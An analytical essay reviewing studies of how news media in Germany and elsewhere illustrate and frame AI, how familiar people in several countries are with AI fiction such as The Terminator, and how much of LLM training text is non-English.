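Many people who study AI believe that newspapers use film robots all the time. Isabella Hermann, who coordinated a research group on machine learning at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, criticised the German media for this in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet. She wrote that German media illustrated articles on AI with the Terminator, Ava from *Ex Machina*, the Cylons from *Battlestar Galactica* or robots that looked like them.

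Hermann thought that science fiction uses robots to tell stories about people, for example about their dread of being destroyed by something they made, and that these stories need an AI with almost magical powers. The AI of 2018 translated texts, detected cancers and helped companies recruit staff. She didn't object to the films, but she feared that their robots would distract people from real problems, such as American policing software that learned from biased records.

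Hermann's post has no figures. It mentions a Twitter hashtag, #notmyrobots, that German researchers had set up for people to post misleading pictures of AI. Hardly anyone would use it to post a sensible picture, so the collection proves that misleading ones exist but can't show how common they are. Lock also says, in *The robot or the brain?*, that the evidence that news articles show AI as robots or brains is anecdotal. A simple count of Terminator pictures would include Hermann's own post, which has a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger as the Terminator at the top.

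### Pictures in six German newspapers and magazines

The best test of the complaint is also German. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examines illustrated articles from six national titles: *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Welt*, *taz*, *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*. Each article had the German for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its headline or subtitle. The study compares 2019, which the German research ministry had declared the science year of AI, with the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The first period yielded 150 images from 125 articles, and the second 668 images from 464 articles.

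Three trained coders recorded the objects in each image, using categories such as humans, robots, computers, nature and symbols. A photograph of an engineer beside a robot counted under both categories. The coders agreed fairly well, with scores between 0.74 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The published percentages are shares of all the objects, 219 in the first period and 1,009 in the second, so they look lower than shares of images would. The last two columns below convert them to estimated shares of images. This is possible because the team's *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024) allows only one entry per main category for each image, however many robots are in it.

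| Object | Share of objects, 2019 | Share of objects, 2022/23 | Share of images, 2019 | Share of images, 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% | about 64% | about 68% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% | about 23% | about 10% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% | about 13% | about 20% |

About two images in three included a person, and by the second period only one in ten included a robot. The people were mostly the subjects of the articles. About a fifth of them were scientists, and managers and people from the arts made up slightly smaller shares. The business pages ran about a third of the illustrated articles, according to an earlier version of the study by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, which probably helps explain the many portraits.

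But Hermann's complaint was about how newspapers picture AI, so portraits of company founders don't count. Only 37% of the images in 2019 and 23% in 2022/23 were meant to show AI itself. If every image with a robot belonged to this group, robots appeared in 63% of the pictures of AI in 2019 and 44% in 2022/23. These are upper limits, since some of the robots may have been in portraits of scientists. Even so, editors who wanted to show AI itself in 2019, just after Hermann wrote, may well have chosen a robot more often than anything else.

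Robots' share of the images fell, but the number of images with robots rose from about 35 in 2019 to 67 in 2022/23 because newspapers published many more articles about AI after ChatGPT. The later figure is still only about one image per month in each of the six titles.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that experience with ChatGPT changed journalists' idea of AI from a humanlike robot to an ordinary computer program. This is plausible, since ChatGPT and computer chips were the two most common computer images in the second period. Articles may also have become easier to illustrate, because after 2022 editors could show a screen that almost every reader knew, which they didn't have in 2019.

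### Robots that may not come from films

The *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* puts film robots, hospital robots and factory machines in the same main category, so none of these figures shows how often film robots appear. A narrower category, "cyborg", accounts for 97% of the robots in 2022/23, but it covers artificial limbs and robotic arms as well as humanoid machines.

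The codebook's rule on film stills excludes the ones most relevant to this section. Coders marked an article as part of a cultural debate if it discussed a film and used a still from it, but not if the still served as a "symbolic image" for another topic. A picture of the T-800 above an article on European regulation would therefore count only as a robot. Schwarzenegger's face could count as a human, and more specifically as an actor, while HAL's red lens might count as a camera.

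The 10% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the share of metal Terminators in these titles in 2022/23, but not on the share of film images of every kind. The share of Terminators could be far lower, since most robots in the news may be real products or generic drawings. Someone who knew the films could check this in an afternoon, because only about a hundred of the 818 images contain a robot.

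### Whether the robots suit the articles

Another common complaint is that editors use pictures of robots to illustrate articles about software that has no body. Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher quoted by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, compares this to illustrating an article about apples with a pear. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Mustaklem mostly blames the companies that sell stock photographs, which offer journalists little besides blue brains, lines of code and robots touching screens. These pictures have hardly changed in ten to twenty-five years. The Royal Society gave much the same explanation for Britain's use of Terminator images. Pictures of robots can also be used in any language without translation.

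Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues concluded that German newspapers mostly avoid this mismatch. Robots made up only 8% of the objects in images beside articles on generative AI, which produces text or pictures. They also wrote that most robot images accompanied topics related to robotics, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

Their own breakdown doesn't support that second claim. Based on its percentages, about 37 of the 72 robots it lists for 2022/23 accompanied articles on generative AI, another 20 accompanied articles on AI in general, and only three accompanied articles on reinforcement learning. In 2019, reinforcement learning accounted for about five of 36. Most articles about ChatGPT had no robot beside them, but generative AI was still the most common subject of the articles that had one in the later period. Mustaklem's complaint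 is therefore fair for many of the robots that appeared, even though there weren't many of them.

It also makes sense that robots often stood for AI in general. *AI in the German Media*, an analysis of four years of newspaper coverage, distinguishes articles about "AI-in-particular" from those about "AI-in-general". A journalist writing about the future of AI has no specific object to photograph, unlike one writing about a cancer scanner.

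### Why other studies find more robots

Earlier research only partly matches the German figures. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kong, who found people in 72% of *The New York Times*'s images of AI and 85% of *China Daily*'s. The German estimate of 68% is close to the American figure. The AI applications shown in Kong's sample were typically humanoid robots. *China Daily* publishes in English for foreigners, so its pictures are weak evidence of what Chinese-language newspapers show.

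In contrast, Zhai and five co-authors, using software rather than human coders, found in 2024 that robots were the most common type of image in articles collected by the website AI Topics, and that their use grew between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't list all the outlets or their countries, or explain in detail how the software recognised images. The study period also ended before ChatGPT was released, when editors could show it instead of robots. Even in the German titles, robots were fairly common in 2019.

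A study's choice of articles can affect its results as much as its choice of outlets. In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) studied selected articles on the risks and dangers of AI in German quality media from January to September 2024. He describes a tendency to illustrate the technology with robots, androids and code, especially where journalists write about its dangers. Robots could still be rare in AI coverage as a whole, because Krause looked only at articles on danger. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also included articles on investors, exhibitions and university research.

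The larger study's results limit this explanation. For 39% of the images from 2022/23, or about 260, its coders found a mention of risk in the image, headline or caption. Even if all 67 images with robots were among these, robots would have appeared in only about a quarter of them. Robots may well have been more common in articles about danger than elsewhere, but most such articles must have used other images. Editors could have changed their habits by 2024, when Krause collected his examples.

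News coverage can make AI frightening without using robots. HIIG's *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026) criticises a February 2026 cover story in *Der Spiegel*, one of the six titles in the study. The magazine described AI as a potential "killing machine" but compared it to the atomic bomb, an image from history rather than film. This time HIIG illustrated its post with an erupting volcano.

### What the articles are about

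Studies of text can cover far more articles than studies of pictures, but most of them sort articles by theme. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) analysed 4,968 articles that German newspapers, broadcasters and technology sites published between 2018 and 2021. The researchers used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They then read the word lists and some sample articles to name the groups.

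They identified 25 topics. "AI in Fiction" made up 4.2% of the coverage, and "Future AI", which includes utopias, dystopias and superintelligence, another 2.7%. Seven economic topics, from trade fairs to smart televisions, together made up about 32%. Only 85 articles, less than 2% of the total, were mainly about fiction.

Some of that fiction wasn't from Hollywood. One of the topic's most typical words is "Tatort", the name of a German television crime series that has run since 1970. The topic covers articles about novels, films and television series that feature AI, so it would not include a business article that joked about Skynet.

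This makes topic modelling nearly useless for counting stock references, because one "like the Terminator" in a thousand-word article about car factories won't change the article's topic. Kieslich and colleagues showed that German journalists seldom wrote about AI mainly as fiction, but some of the other 95% of articles may still have mentioned a film in passing.

The study with the widest range of languages, *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), covers only headlines. Two researchers at the University of Málaga collected 1,682 of them from one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The headlines came from equal periods before and after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to measure "AI anxiety", which they defined as the uneasy sense that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who make it.

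The researchers built an index of headline features, beginning with ones such as whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it took a verb normally used for people, how often the headline referred to the future or to uncertainty, and whether it used clickbait such as unanswered questions. A language model also checked for the four fears from Cave and Dihal's list, including uprising. The researchers dropped five features that fitted badly with the rest, combined the remaining nine statistically, and scaled the result from 0 to 10.

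After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.6% overall. It rose by 61.4% in the regional papers, which included *La Voz de Galicia* (Spanish), *Ouest-France* (French) and *Münchner Merkur* (German), but fell by 6.8% in the national ones. The fall broadly matches the smaller share of robots in Germany's national press. The regional rise suggests that studies of national newspapers can miss a lot.

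The index can't be used to tell how much of this anxiety came from films, because it has no feature for film names. A headline about ChatGPT wanting to escape could raise the index without mentioning Skynet, while "The Terminator returns to cinemas" might not raise it. The nine features are also only loosely consistent with one another. Their reliability score is 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7, so it would be risky to read much into a change of six or seven per cent.

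### How existential risk ranks

If Hollywood supplied most of the world's worries about AI, we might expect journalists to write mainly about machines that threaten humanity. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles from national news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024 and collected from an initial list of 1.2 million links. A language model found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of these articles and sorted the effects into categories.

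| Risk | Share of articles that report a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

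Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories of negative effect. It would make up less than 3% of all the articles collected, because most reported no negative effect. The ranking is incomplete because Allaham and colleagues kept only six of their twelve original categories, the ones the language model classified well enough. Some of the dropped categories could have ranked above existential risk.

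The regional differences were small. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most often, in about 9% of articles, and African outlets least often. The African result is consistent with Nkoala and colleagues' finding that journalists there mostly presented AI as a practical tool. Political leaning mattered about as much as region, with right-wing outlets mentioning existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%.

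The study covers 27 countries, but Allaham and colleagues searched only for articles in English, using English keywords and a list of English-language news sites. Their Middle Eastern articles come from outlets that foreigners and educated locals read, so they are weak evidence of what someone in Cairo reads in Arabic. They also measured a theme rather than references to films. Most people who warn that AI could destroy humanity don't mention *The Terminator*, and people who mention the film are often making fun of the warning.

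*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* comes closer to comparing stories. It counts the hopes and fears from Cave and Dihal's list in British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers. The same hopes and fears appeared in all four countries, but their frequency differed in ways that matched each country's political and economic stake in AI. In every country, journalists tended to describe AI as bound to save or ruin people, and paid less attention to how institutions might steer it.

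This modestly supports the idea that countries rework a shared set of stories, since they drew on the same repertoire with different emphasis. But the list comes from English-language stories, and comparing countries doesn't necessarily mean comparing languages, since India has many large English-language newspapers and China has *China Daily*.

### Whether robot pictures make people afraid

Much of the interest in these images comes from a belief that they make the public afraid of AI, a supposed effect sometimes called "Terminator syndrome". For it to be real, film images would have to be common, readers would have to connect them with actual AI, and that connection would have to make readers more afraid. Counting pictures can test only the first condition.

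Hermann's HIIG post describes Germans as unusually afraid of AI and adds that the media echo these fears in their choice of pictures. The post is often taken as an example of the belief that such pictures cause fear, but in her account the fear comes first. An editor who picks a Terminator because readers are already nervous hasn't necessarily made them nervous. Hermann's main worry was distraction, and pictures could distract readers from biased software without frightening them.

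Pictures may have some effect on readers. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research that readers notice pictures more than text and remember them easily, and that the picture often prevails when the two conflict. If so, readers of an article that calmly explains a chatbot but shows a metal skull could remember the skull more than the explanation. A few striking pictures might also have more influence than their number suggests.

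In the German figures, the share of images with a robot fell by more than half between 2019 and 2022/23, while the share with risks in the picture or text rose from 26% to 39%. Journalists evidently wrote about danger without relying on robot images. These figures don't rule out an effect of robot images on readers, because ChatGPT changed both the pictures and the subject at the same time.

People can also be gloomier than the news. *An Alien in the Newsroom* cites the 2023 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, in which 42% of the material in digital news outlets was optimistic about AI and 13% was pessimistic. On social media, 23% was optimistic and 31% was pessimistic. If people's fears came mainly from the news, one would expect the news to be at least as pessimistic as they were. Their fears could also have come directly from films or from worries about work.

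The same article cites a survey by Sartori and Bocca of more than 5,000 people, who tended to view AI negatively. Some were worried even by stories meant to be hopeful, such as AI that makes people immortal or satisfies their desires. Images of killer robots do not easily explain those worries. Together with the British survey in which hardly anyone mentioned *The Terminator*, this makes it unlikely that film images are the main reason people fear AI, as a strong version of the Terminator syndrome would claim. A weaker version, in which the images add a little to existing fears, remains possible.

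Researchers could test the weaker version by showing randomly chosen groups the same article with a Terminator, a generic robot, a portrait or no picture, then asking how worried they were, immediately and again a few weeks later. If the Terminator worried people no more than the generic robot, the film would probably matter less than the metal body. The test would have to be repeated in several languages, since an image that seems threatening in one country may seem funny in another.

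### Counting the films themselves

None of these studies counts the names of films or film characters. The text they analyze is in English, German, French and Spanish, except in the comparison with Chinese and Indian newspapers, whose language can't be inferred from their country. None of the studies was designed to cover Japanese, Korean, Russian or Arabic news.

The best figures are for German, and they suggest that film images are a small part of AI coverage in the national press. Robots of any kind appeared in about a tenth of the pictures in 2022/23, and fiction was a minor topic in the years before. The handful of July 2026 reports on OpenAI and Hugging Face, written in several languages, also suggest this, since most mentioned no film. But the German picture data end in October 2023, before most of today's AI coverage appeared.

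The missing count would not be difficult to make. If about 5% of articles on AI mention a film, a random sample of roughly 460 articles in each language would estimate the share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Readers would check each article for the films' local names and for decorative stills, and note which writers rejected the comparison. Without that note, Hermann's post, which has the Terminator at the top but asks editors to stop using it, would count as an example of the habit.

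## Which AI stories people in different countries know

The German press prints few pictures of robots, but its readers may still all know *The Terminator*. Researchers have to ask people which stories they know, and hardly any have done so in several countries at once. The main exception is *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. It examined how the public imagines AI weapons and whether fiction affects what people think about regulating them.

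The researchers had planned to include China and Russia, but the polling company YouGov did not get legal approval there, so they added France and India instead. The survey therefore does not cover the Chinese or Russian traditions. The Indian respondents answered in English, so only the French and Japanese respondents, 1,016 people in total, answered in another language.

### Four stories about weapons

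Bode and colleagues chose the four of Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears that seemed most relevant to war. They reworded the descriptions that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal had used in Britain.

| Story | Description in the British survey | Description in the four-country survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | AI might strengthen our military power through smarter weapons | AI can produce more capable weapons, which can attack or protect the humans who made them |
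| Uprising | Computers might become more powerful than us | A malevolent superintelligence could overthrow its creators |
| Alienation | We might come to prefer AI to human company | AI raises questions about what it means to be human, and whether machines can learn it |
| Gratification | AI might become the perfect friend | AI can provide companionship, including friendship, guardianship and service |

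The new wording changes alienation the most. Someone who recognised it in 2023 may have been thinking of a film like *Blade Runner*, in which machines can pass for people, rather than of lonely people who talk only to machines. Dominance is barely a story, since it has no characters or ending. The question was about fiction, but some people may have recognised it from news reports about drones in Ukraine.

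Respondents said whether they knew each story from books, comics, films, television, video games or other fiction, answering yes, no or unsure. They then picked the story that had most influenced their thinking, or "none of them". Next, they described in their own words anything important in their own country's popular media that was missing from the four stories. In the last two questions, they said whether fiction had influenced their views on regulation, and how.

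Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries, followed by alienation and uprising, with gratification last. In India, 395 of the 510 respondents (77%) knew the dominance story, and 57% to 61% knew each of the others. Indians and Americans were the most familiar with the stories overall.

Bode and colleagues write that most respondents in each country knew all four stories. This is doubtful for Japan, where 48% were unsure whether they knew the gratification story, so a majority could have known it only if fewer than 2% answered "no".

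### Japan and India

The countries differed more in how much the stories had influenced people than in how familiar people were with them. In Japan, 34% of respondents said none of the four stories had influenced their thinking, compared with 9% in India. Dominance was the most influential story in every country. Uprising came second in France, India and the United States, but had little influence in Japan.

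Bode and colleagues interpreted the answers as texts and did no statistical analysis. With about 500 people per country, a rough calculation puts the gap of 25 percentage points between Japan and India at about ten times the standard error, which suggests that the gap is real. Differences of less than around six points may be due to chance.

Besides sampling error, differences in how people answer surveys may distort comparisons between countries. Japanese respondents chose "unsure" far more often than the others throughout the survey, and Bode and colleagues cite research that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers in polls. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, warn that people on Indian survey panels are especially likely to give answers they think will please. Japanese and Indian respondents could therefore have been influenced equally by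 the same film and still have answered differently.

Japanese respondents may also have found the subject of AI weapons remote. Several wrote that Japan has no army, that its constitution is pacifist or that there should be no war. The friendly robots of Japanese fiction, such as Doraemon, also have little to do with weapons. The view that local traditions stay distinct would predict the uprising story's low influence in Japan, but a survey about nursing robots might have been a fairer test of that view.

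### Why people are poor judges of their own influences

The question about influence requires people to know where their opinions came from, and they often don't. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Similarly, someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve could have forgotten that it made them afraid of robots. Other people may blame the film for a fear they got from the news.

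In India, 57% of respondents said that fiction had influenced their views on whether to regulate AI weapons. When asked to explain, 50% of the sample said they didn't know and another 15% gave invalid answers, including text pasted from websites and some apparently written by an AI. So at least 22% of the Indian sample reported an influence without giving a usable explanation. In Japan, 76% answered "don't know" to the follow-up question.

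Bode and colleagues acknowledge that these questions required a lot of introspection. The survey also took only three or four minutes, although five of its ten questions asked for a written answer. The researchers decline to draw a firm conclusion about how much fiction affects views on regulation, which seems right.

### Where people had met the uprising story

In the four-country survey, respondents in every country readily connected the story of a machine uprising with *The Terminator* or similar English-language films. This is some evidence that they know the story from Hollywood, although people can also learn it from other sources.

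The questionnaire had already reminded respondents of *The Terminator* before they reached the four stories. They had looked at several pictures, including one of a humanoid killer robot, and ticked which of fifteen Western films and series they had seen. The list included *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but no Indian, Japanese or French titles. The people who then mentioned *The Terminator* may well have known it for decades, but they might not have thought of it without the list.

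That list could have been the most useful part of the survey for measuring Hollywood's reach, because the number of French and Japanese people who had seen each film would be better evidence of it than their familiarity with "dominance". Respondents also said whether they thought the films portrayed AI weapons in a universal or a particularly Western way. Bode and colleagues' article leaves out both questions and concentrates on the four stories and regulation.

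The written answers are better evidence of local stories, because respondents had to supply the titles themselves. Indians most often named *Enthiran* (as *Robot*), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*, all of which combine Hollywood-style machines with Indian plots or morals. A few mentioned the *Mahabharata*, an ancient Sanskrit epic about a war between cousins. They may have been thinking of weapons like the god Krishna's discus, which finds its target and returns to him. The Indian respondents named these works even though they were answering in English and had just read a list of Western titles.

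Bode and colleagues report that more than 25% of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films. This figure probably covers only the 39% of the Indian sample who gave a substantive answer, in which case about 50 people, or 10% of the sample, named a work. If a quarter of the whole sample had done so, such answers would have made up about two-thirds of the substantive ones, but Bode and colleagues also say that no single type of answer was prevalent.

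Japanese respondents mostly named whole genres, such as anime. One of the few specific titles was "AI Collapse", probably the 2020 Japanese film *AI Hōkai*, in which a medical AI starts deciding who should live and who should die. Viewers of that film would know a Japanese story about a machine turning on people. The filmmakers could have borrowed the idea from Hollywood, but a survey of viewers can't show whether they did.

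In France, nobody named a French story about AI. One answer cited *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about household robots, and another cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Some respondents quoted a line attributed to the Renaissance writer François Rabelais, that science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul. French fiction does include stories about AI, such as Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), in which a computer rules a city and forbids emotion. It came out three years before *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The absence of *Alphaville* from the answers suggests that French stories about AI weapons don't come readily to mind in France, but 31% of the French sample answered "don't know", and the question was confusing.

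Bode and colleagues had expected more local stories, especially from Japan. They also found that many people worried less about machines rebelling than about machines malfunctioning or bad people using them. They therefore suggest that the Terminator image may be less influential than researchers generally assume.

### Named films in Britain and Germany

Kanta Dihal, who worked on the British survey, gave a more Hollywood-centred account of its results in Research Comms' *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*. She said the films that had influenced most people were *The Terminator*, Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and *I, Robot*, and called this a very narrow set of ways to imagine life with intelligent machines. She gave no percentages, so "influenced most people" could mean that a majority named these films, or only that people named them more often than any others.

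Her account can be true even though the survey's published results show that hardly anyone mentioned *The Terminator* when describing AI. People may seldom think of a film when they describe AI, yet easily name one when asked about films.

The three films Dihal named are all American, but they tell different stories. In *A.I.* (2001), a robot boy longs for his adoptive mother to love him, so he is closer to Pinocchio and Astro Boy than to Skynet. The computer in *I, Robot* (2004) seizes power to protect people from themselves. Britons who draw on all three films would therefore have more than one picture of AI, even if every picture came from Hollywood.

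The best figures for named characters outside the English-speaking world come from Germany, where the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,283 people aged sixteen and over. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the industrial technology company Yokogawa, the Terminator represented AI for 76% of them, the robot R2-D2 from *Star Wars* for 65%, and K.I.T.T., the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*, for 59%.

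These figures strongly suggest that Germans are familiar with American characters, and make it unlikely that people need newspapers to remind them of the Terminator. But the percentages add up to 200, so respondents could evidently choose several characters, and may have picked them from a list. The figures therefore measure recognition, not which characters Germans think of first. The Hollywood machines familiar to Germans also include loyal helpers, R2-D2 and K.I.T.T., as well as a killer.

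### Knowing the plot and believing it

Far fewer Germans expect the plot of *The Terminator* to come true. In a survey of 1,004 people, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) found that 20% believed machines would one day take over the world. About a quarter expected AI to fail and disappoint the high hopes for it. If the two German samples are comparable, no more than about a quarter of those who linked AI with the Terminator expected machines to take over.

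International surveys also suggest that familiarity and fear are separate. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, before ChatGPT existed. 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% from social media and 42% from television reports. The researchers also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and grouped the answers.

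| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% | 22% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% | 19% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% | 34% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% | 19% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% | 24% |

France closely resembles the three mainly English-speaking rich countries. This fits the French answers to Bode and colleagues, which mostly followed stories familiar from English-language fiction. Wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. South Korea is also rich, but its respondents were less than half as likely as the French to express worry, and many described AI as an everyday convenience. The "futuristic" group included mentions of robots and other science fiction ideas, but also remarks that AI is advanced, so the high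 Korean and Brazilian figures can't be attributed to films.

Respondents in India were the least worried and the most excited. This may partly reflect a wish to please, which Kelley and colleagues warn about, and the online samples in India, Nigeria and Brazil were less representative than those in richer countries. But more recent polling found a similar pattern. When YouGov asked people in 17 markets about AI's growing role in everyday life, concern was highest in France (27%) and the United States (26%), while Entrepreneur reported from the same survey that 30% of Indians were excited. In two earlier Ipsos polls, India was also the only country where more people supported autonomous weapons than opposed them, with 56% in favour in 2020.

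The Indians in Bode and colleagues' sample knew the AI stories about as well as the Americans did, yet India is not among the countries where fear of AI is relatively high. Knowing these stories is therefore not enough to make people afraid. Indians may take a different lesson from the same films, or they may judge AI by the jobs and services they expect from it.

### Longer conversations

People who have hours to talk might mention stories that a four-minute questionnaire misses. For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held discussions in July and August 2024 with members of the public who had different levels of knowledge about AI, including 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. In sessions of three and a half or six hours, participants discussed what a desirable future with generative AI might look like in education, public services,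 or arts and culture.

These dialogues can't show which films the participants knew, because the organisers asked what role people would give AI and what rules or other measures would make it valuable to society. Asking for a desirable future also steers people away from talking about Skynet. The participants learned about the technology before and during the sessions, so their conclusions reflect informed opinion more than the picture of AI they arrived with.

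The method would still suit a study of stories. Researchers could let similar groups talk about AI for an hour before teaching them anything, and record every film, character or proverb they mentioned unprompted. Hohendanner and colleagues were trying to challenge accounts of AI that come mainly from industry, so they were evidently more concerned with how companies shape the public's idea of AI than with how film studios do.

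### What the answers favour

The strongest evidence that Hollywood dominates comes from which AI stories people recognise. Germans know the Terminator, and people in France, India and Japan recognise at least some of the plots in Cave and Dihal's mostly English-language list. France is the clearest case in the four-country survey, because its respondents named no French AI story. But recognising a plot from a list is a weak test, and respondents could have learned several of these plots from sources other than Hollywood.

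The survey results from India support the view that local storytellers rework Hollywood's AI imagery. When Indians could name their own examples, they most often named Indian films that had put Hollywood-style machines to new uses. This evidence covers only which works people remember, because the survey doesn't show what viewers made of them.

The uprising story had little influence in Japan, which somewhat supports the case for distinct traditions, but Japanese caution in polls or the focus on weapons could also explain that result. Japanese respondents named few local works, although they were invited to.

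Newer surveys mostly ask how people feel about AI, which doesn't help to separate the three views. A better survey would first ask people to name a fictional AI, then ask what it did and where they encountered it. It would show them a list only after those questions, and the list would include local titles as well as American ones. If most people in Osaka named Doraemon and most people in Lyon named the Terminator, those answers would be much better evidence than a tick beside "uprising".

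## How much non-English text adds to what models read about AI

A language model first learns stories about AI from its training text, most of which is in English. Text in other languages could make the model's picture of AI more varied by adding stories that English lacks. It could also reduce the share of the model's reading about AI that repeats the common trope of machines turning on their makers.

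Non-English text can lower the share of documents with killer robots without adding any new stories, as a million Korean product announcements would. It can also add a new story while barely changing that share, as a single untranslated Tamil robot novel would.

### How much of the text is English

Estimates of the English share of the web range from a fifth to a half, partly because they count different things. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026. Many AI developers take their text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 42.1% of the archive's pages are in English. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20%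 of all web pages were in English in April 2026 and 19% were in Chinese.

Chinese makes up only 5.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, far below OBDILCI's figure for its share of the web. OBDILCI's figures rest partly on estimates, but if they are roughly right, Common Crawl severely underrepresents the Chinese web, including whatever Chinese writers publish there about AI.

Few developers publish the language mix of their training text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the language of each passage. They assumed that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text. Meta published figures for Llama 2, and the method ranked that model's languages in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The percentages can be inaccurate even when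 the ranking is good, so the estimates for other models are rough.

Some research groups release the text itself. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in almost 200 languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained on text that is about 40% non-English.

| Text | English share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
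| Common Crawl | 43% | Sampled documents |
| HPLT 3.0 | 55% | Tokens |
| Apertus | about 60% | Developers' description |
| Qwen 3 | 73% | Estimate from the model's output |
| Gemma 3 | 75% | Estimate from the model's output |
| Llama 2 | 90% | Developer's figure |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | Estimate from the model's output |

Most of these models are trained on a much higher share of English than Common Crawl contains, and on very little text in some other languages. Russian is 9.8% of Takase and Honda's Common Crawl sample but an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's training text. For Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, an estimated 22.8% of the training text is Chinese, and all languages other than Chinese and English combined make up less than 4%. Even developers who want more of a language may add only a little. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes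 German as deliberately over-represented at 7.2% of the first training phase, compared with 5% for all non-English languages combined in a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

These percentages cover text on every subject. No one seems to have published the language mix of documents about AI. English may make up a larger share of those, because so many AI companies and researchers publish in English.

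### English content in other languages

A document in Portuguese may contain content first written in English, because a person or a machine translated it or a journalist retold an English article. People have long translated more books out of English than into it. Machine translation is cheaper and has probably produced much more text.

The best-known measurement comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which uses pages that Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers found 6.4 billion sentences that appear on the web in two or more of 90 languages. They found counterparts in another language for 17.5% of all distinct French sentences and 9.4% of English ones. The study's most quoted figure, 57.1%, is the share of these matched sentences, not of the whole web, that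 appear in three or more languages.

Thompson and colleagues used translation quality as evidence of machine translation. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were on average, as one would expect if people paid for careful translation into one language and used software for twenty. They concluded that machine-translated text made up a large part of all web text in smaller languages.

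The pages that software translated into many languages probably did not have much about killer robots. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences found in two languages and 40.1% of those found in eight or more. The share for books, arts and entertainment was 8.0% in the first group and 5.4% in the second, and the share for news was also lower in the second. Many of the opinion sentences came from hastily written advice articles, including one with tips for new boat owners.

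Newer measurements are patchy. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a web collection that Google researchers assembled. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were Hebrew that software had mistaken for Yiddish. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. However, mC4 dates from around 2020, so its text is hardly newer than Thompson's. Yiddish is also a small language, so the result may not apply to Spanish or Japanese.

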